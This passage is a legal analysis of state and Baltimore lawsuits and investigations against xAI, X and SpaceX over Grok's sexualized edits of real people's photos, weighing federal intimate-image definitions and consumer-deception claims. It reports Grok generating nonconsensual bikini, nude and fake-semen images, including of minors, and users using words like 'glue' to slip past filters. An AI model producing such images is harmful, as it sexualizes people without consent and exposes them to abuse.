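| Opaque bikini | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent bikini | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Nude | Yes | Yes | Yes, on any sensible reading |
| Ordinary clothes, with fake semen | Probably | Probably | Not by its wording |

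An opaque bikini covers everything on the list. A bikini edit could therefore fall under the act only if it showed "sexually explicit conduct", which includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court held that videos of clothed girls could meet that description because the camera had lingered on those parts of their bodies. A bikini edit of a child in a sexual pose may therefore be CSAM, but it is hard to argue that an ordinary bikini edit of an adult shows sexually explicit conduct.

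The answer for a transparent bikini depends on what "uncovered" means. A prosecutor would argue that see-through fabric covers nothing. A defendant could reply that lawmakers know how to include see-through clothing when they want to. Virginia's law on material harmful to minors, for example, defines nudity to include body parts with "less than a full opaque covering", but Congress used no such phrase. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument if the picture clearly shows a nipple, but a poor one if Grok only hinted at what is underneath. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* rightly calls the legal status of "undressed" images unsettled.

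A nude edit is the easy case, though a defendant might still argue that the picture was obviously fake. SpaceX has made a similar argument in Britain, where Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing it over sexualized images of her. Claims Journal reports that the company argues obviously fictitious AI content can't breach a person's right to privacy. Under the US act, the test is whether a reasonable person would be unable to tell the picture from a real one. A photorealistic nude should meet that test even if it appears under a request to undress someone, but a court could decide to take the surrounding thread into account.

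The last row covers the "glue" and "donut glaze" requests. Because sexual fluids are on the list, an edit that shows them may be an intimate image under federal law even if the woman is fully dressed, whereas putting her in a bikini is not enough. A defendant would say the picture showed glue, but that would be hard to believe if the user had chosen the word to get past a filter.

So the attorneys general used "NCII" for many pictures that federal law does not treat as intimate. That is defensible in ordinary English, since a woman whose picture strangers have edited to show her in a bikini has lost control of how her body appears. But a reader who applied the federal definition to the letter would greatly overestimate how much of Grok's January output was criminal. Few if any of the 74 successful prompts in the Reuters tests are likely to have produced an intimate image as the act defines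 it, since the reporters did not ask for nudity.

By November, at least one signatory was using the term NCII more carefully. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* lists NCII, "other non-consensual sexualized images" and CSAM as separate categories.

### California and Arizona

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, he relied mainly on laws about the images themselves. According to the California Attorney General, he demanded that xAI stop:

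- creating or publishing digital sexually explicit material of people who had not consented or were minors;
- facilitating, or aiding and abetting, the creation or publication of such material by others;
- creating or helping to create images of minors in sexual conduct.

He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing. He cited the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, parts of its penal code, and its unfair competition law, section 17200 of the business code. That law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so proving that xAI had broken the deepfake law would also prove the unfair competition claim.

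Of the three demands, the one about facilitating is closest to the design-based argument. Under it, xAI could be in breach even if a court regarded the user as the maker of a picture. Bonta also wrote that spicy mode had "unsurprisingly resulted" in content that sexualizes people without consent. The AGs later made the same complaint about marketing in nearly the same words.

The California attorney general's demands concern explicit material. He threatened xAI with more than the 35 attorneys general did a week later, but they also wanted it to stop bikini edits. xAI could have met all of California's demands and still produced most of the pictures that people associate with that January.

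The Independent reported that Bonta's office had told Reuters its investigation was "still very much underway". It was still open in April, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had also opened an investigation in January. Claims Journal describes Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November, as the first states to do so, so neither Bonta nor Mayes had sued by then.

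### Baltimore's complaint

Baltimore sued X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX on 24 March, before any state had gone to court. It sued under the city's consumer protection ordinance, which follows Maryland's state law. The city repeats nearly every objection to Grok's design in the AGs' letter, including those about the edit button, spicy mode and public posting, and presents them as evidence of deceptive and unfair business practices.

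To prove deception under Maryland law, Baltimore must identify a statement with the "capacity, tendency, or effect" of misleading consumers, or an important fact that the company left out. It doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. The city relies heavily on X's rules, which advertise "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and ban nonconsensual nudity. It argues that these rules were false because Grok was breaking them.

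The account that posted the pictures belonged to xAI, and people can reasonably expect a company to follow its own rules. This makes it much weaker for X to argue that its rules prohibit certain conduct by users but don't guarantee that nobody will engage in it. That would be a good defense if strangers had uploaded the pictures, since every social network bans some material that appears on it anyway.

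Some of the other statements are less useful to the city. It quotes the phrase "maximal truth seeking" from the marketing, but that phrase is about accuracy, and a court is unlikely to read it as a promise about nudity.

A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. The complaint cites a 1980 policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked whether a practice injures consumers and whether it violates public policy. Congress narrowed the federal test in 1994, so the FTC must now show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Maryland courts are supposed to give weight to federal interpretations.

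This theory best fits the complaint about Grok's design. As the city points out, a woman can't avoid an edit by declining to use Grok, because somebody else makes the request. The company would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harm, and it is hard to see what consumers gain from a tool that undresses strangers. Its best argument is probably that a check would wrongly refuse some harmless edits, but one limited to sexual edits of real people should rarely do so.

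It is harder for Baltimore to show who was injured as a consumer, because someone whose photo a stranger took from Instagram may never have used X. The city responds partly by estimating that 175,000 to 180,000 of its residents have X accounts and saying they were "directly exposed" to Grok's images or to the risk of becoming a target. The national figures it cites give about 174,000, and many of those people may never have opened a thread where Grok had posted. They all ran some risk of becoming a target, but a court may want evidence of more than that risk.

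The city wants the maximum penalty for each violation, restitution, surrender of profits, and court orders that would change the platform's design and marketing.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits in their state courts. Both hired the law firm of a former New Jersey attorney general, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

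In public, both men still made the design-based argument. In Duncan's press release, Rayfield said SpaceX had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place". He also called the lack of safety measures "a feature, not a bug", echoing the January letter. Virginia's complaint also repeats the comparison with other companies, arguing that most major developers had designed their products so that people could not use them to make sexualized images. That claim is a little too strong, since people had obtained bikini deepfakes from ChatGPT and Gemini.

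In court, however, the states' main claim is deception. Virginia sued under its Consumer Protection Act, and Oregon under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. According to OPB, Virginia argued that the companies had falsely claimed "that they implemented and enforced safeguards". Jones said he was acting for the millions of Virginians with X accounts who had been misled about the safety of their "data and images".

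The wording of these laws probably explains much of the change. Virginia's act prohibits a list of deceptive practices and has no general ban on unfair ones. Oregon's is also mostly a list, and the state can sue over other unfair conduct only if its attorney general has already made a rule against it. Baltimore could plead unfairness directly because Maryland's law includes it. A claim about the company's own statements also avoids much of the dispute over Section 230. The state doesn't have to prove that any particular picture was illegal, which is a big advantage because so many of the pictures showed swimwear.

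### The statements in dispute

To win on deception, a state generally has to show that a company said something false or misleading, that it would mislead a reasonable consumer, and that it was important enough to affect what people do. The January announcements are the most promising evidence. X's post of 14 January, as quoted by Harrison Dupré, claimed "zero tolerance" for child exploitation, "non-consensual nudity, and unwanted sexual content." By the next day, journalists were reporting that xAI's own app still made nude pictures of real people. The Record reports that the states cite the "zero tolerance" assurances and allege that Grok can still produce nonconsensual images.

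The announcement about revealing clothing is harder to challenge, because X said only that it had taken measures to stop the @Grok account from making such edits, which was mostly true. Virginia argues that the announcement was misleading because people could still make the images through the app and website. The company will say that it never claimed otherwise. But under consumer law, the impression a statement leaves matters as well as its literal meaning, and the state can point out that even Bloomberg Law described the measure as covering Grok in general.

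Jones would need to show that the assurances mattered to Virginians, for example because people kept posting photos or left old ones up, and this may be harder to prove than that the assurances were false. From 2 January onward the news was full of stories about what Grok did to such photos, so the company can argue that nobody was still relying on its rules. That argument is stronger for the first half of January than for the period after the announcement, when a reasonable person might well have believed the problem was solved.

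According to Claims Journal, the states have also described spicy mode as letting users turn an existing photo of a person into a nude image or video, but in August 2025 xAI did not offer the mode for uploaded photos. The description may be accurate for a later version, but the states will need precise dates to show that particular statements were false when xAI made them.

SpaceX has been more candid with investors. PC Gamer quotes a passage from the filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that offering features such as spicy mode could lead to enforcement actions, lawsuits and "claims of harm". SpaceX also warned that it might lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, The Star reported. These warnings came months after the January statements, so they don't show what the company knew at the time. They would be more useful as evidence against any reassurances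 it has given consumers since.

### Penalties and the company's answer

The states want civil penalties, damages, their legal costs, the companies' illegal profits and court orders against further violations. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each misleading statement is one violation, 20 statements would cost $50,000, a trivial amount for SpaceX. If each Virginian who received a false assurance is a separate violation, two million account holders would bring the total to $5 billion. These counts are hypothetical, and courts have a good deal of discretion, but the gap between the totals shows why the company will fight over the method. Oregon's law allows up to $25,000 per willful violation, which means one the company knew or should have known was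 illegal. The AGs' January letter imposed nothing, but it could help prove that later violations were willful.

On the day of the lawsuits, X's safety team said it had blocked prompts that could produce such material and that the people who tried to make it had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Claims Journal. The statement did not mention the lawsuits directly. It addresses the claim that the company had done nothing, but not the claim that the company had overstated what it had done. It is also hard to reconcile with the Reuters tests, in which plain requests worked.

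A deception claim also has a drawback for the states, because xAI could in principle comply by warning users that Grok may sexualize their photos. That warning would end the deception without protecting anyone. To order a change in the product, a court would have to accept stronger safeguards as a suitable remedy for false claims about safeguards. Such an order would follow more naturally from a violation under an unfairness theory like Baltimore's.

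### The other signatories

The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* stressed that the January letter was bipartisan. The two attorneys general who sued in November are both Democrats, according to OPB.

Two lawsuits don't support much of a conclusion, because other signatories may be investigating, negotiating or waiting to see how these cases go. Minnesota was already in court with xAI over the state's nudification ban. Some may have preferred to keep talking. In January, Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday hoped that "ongoing discussions" with xAI would lead to lasting changes, according to LegalReader. Jones told Reuters that attorneys general had "stepped into the breach" because the federal government had not acted. Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, had said after the Reuters tests that the FTC could take up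 the matter but that state action was more likely.

As of early December 2026, the November cases were less than two weeks old, so no court had yet ruled on whether SpaceX had deceived anyone.
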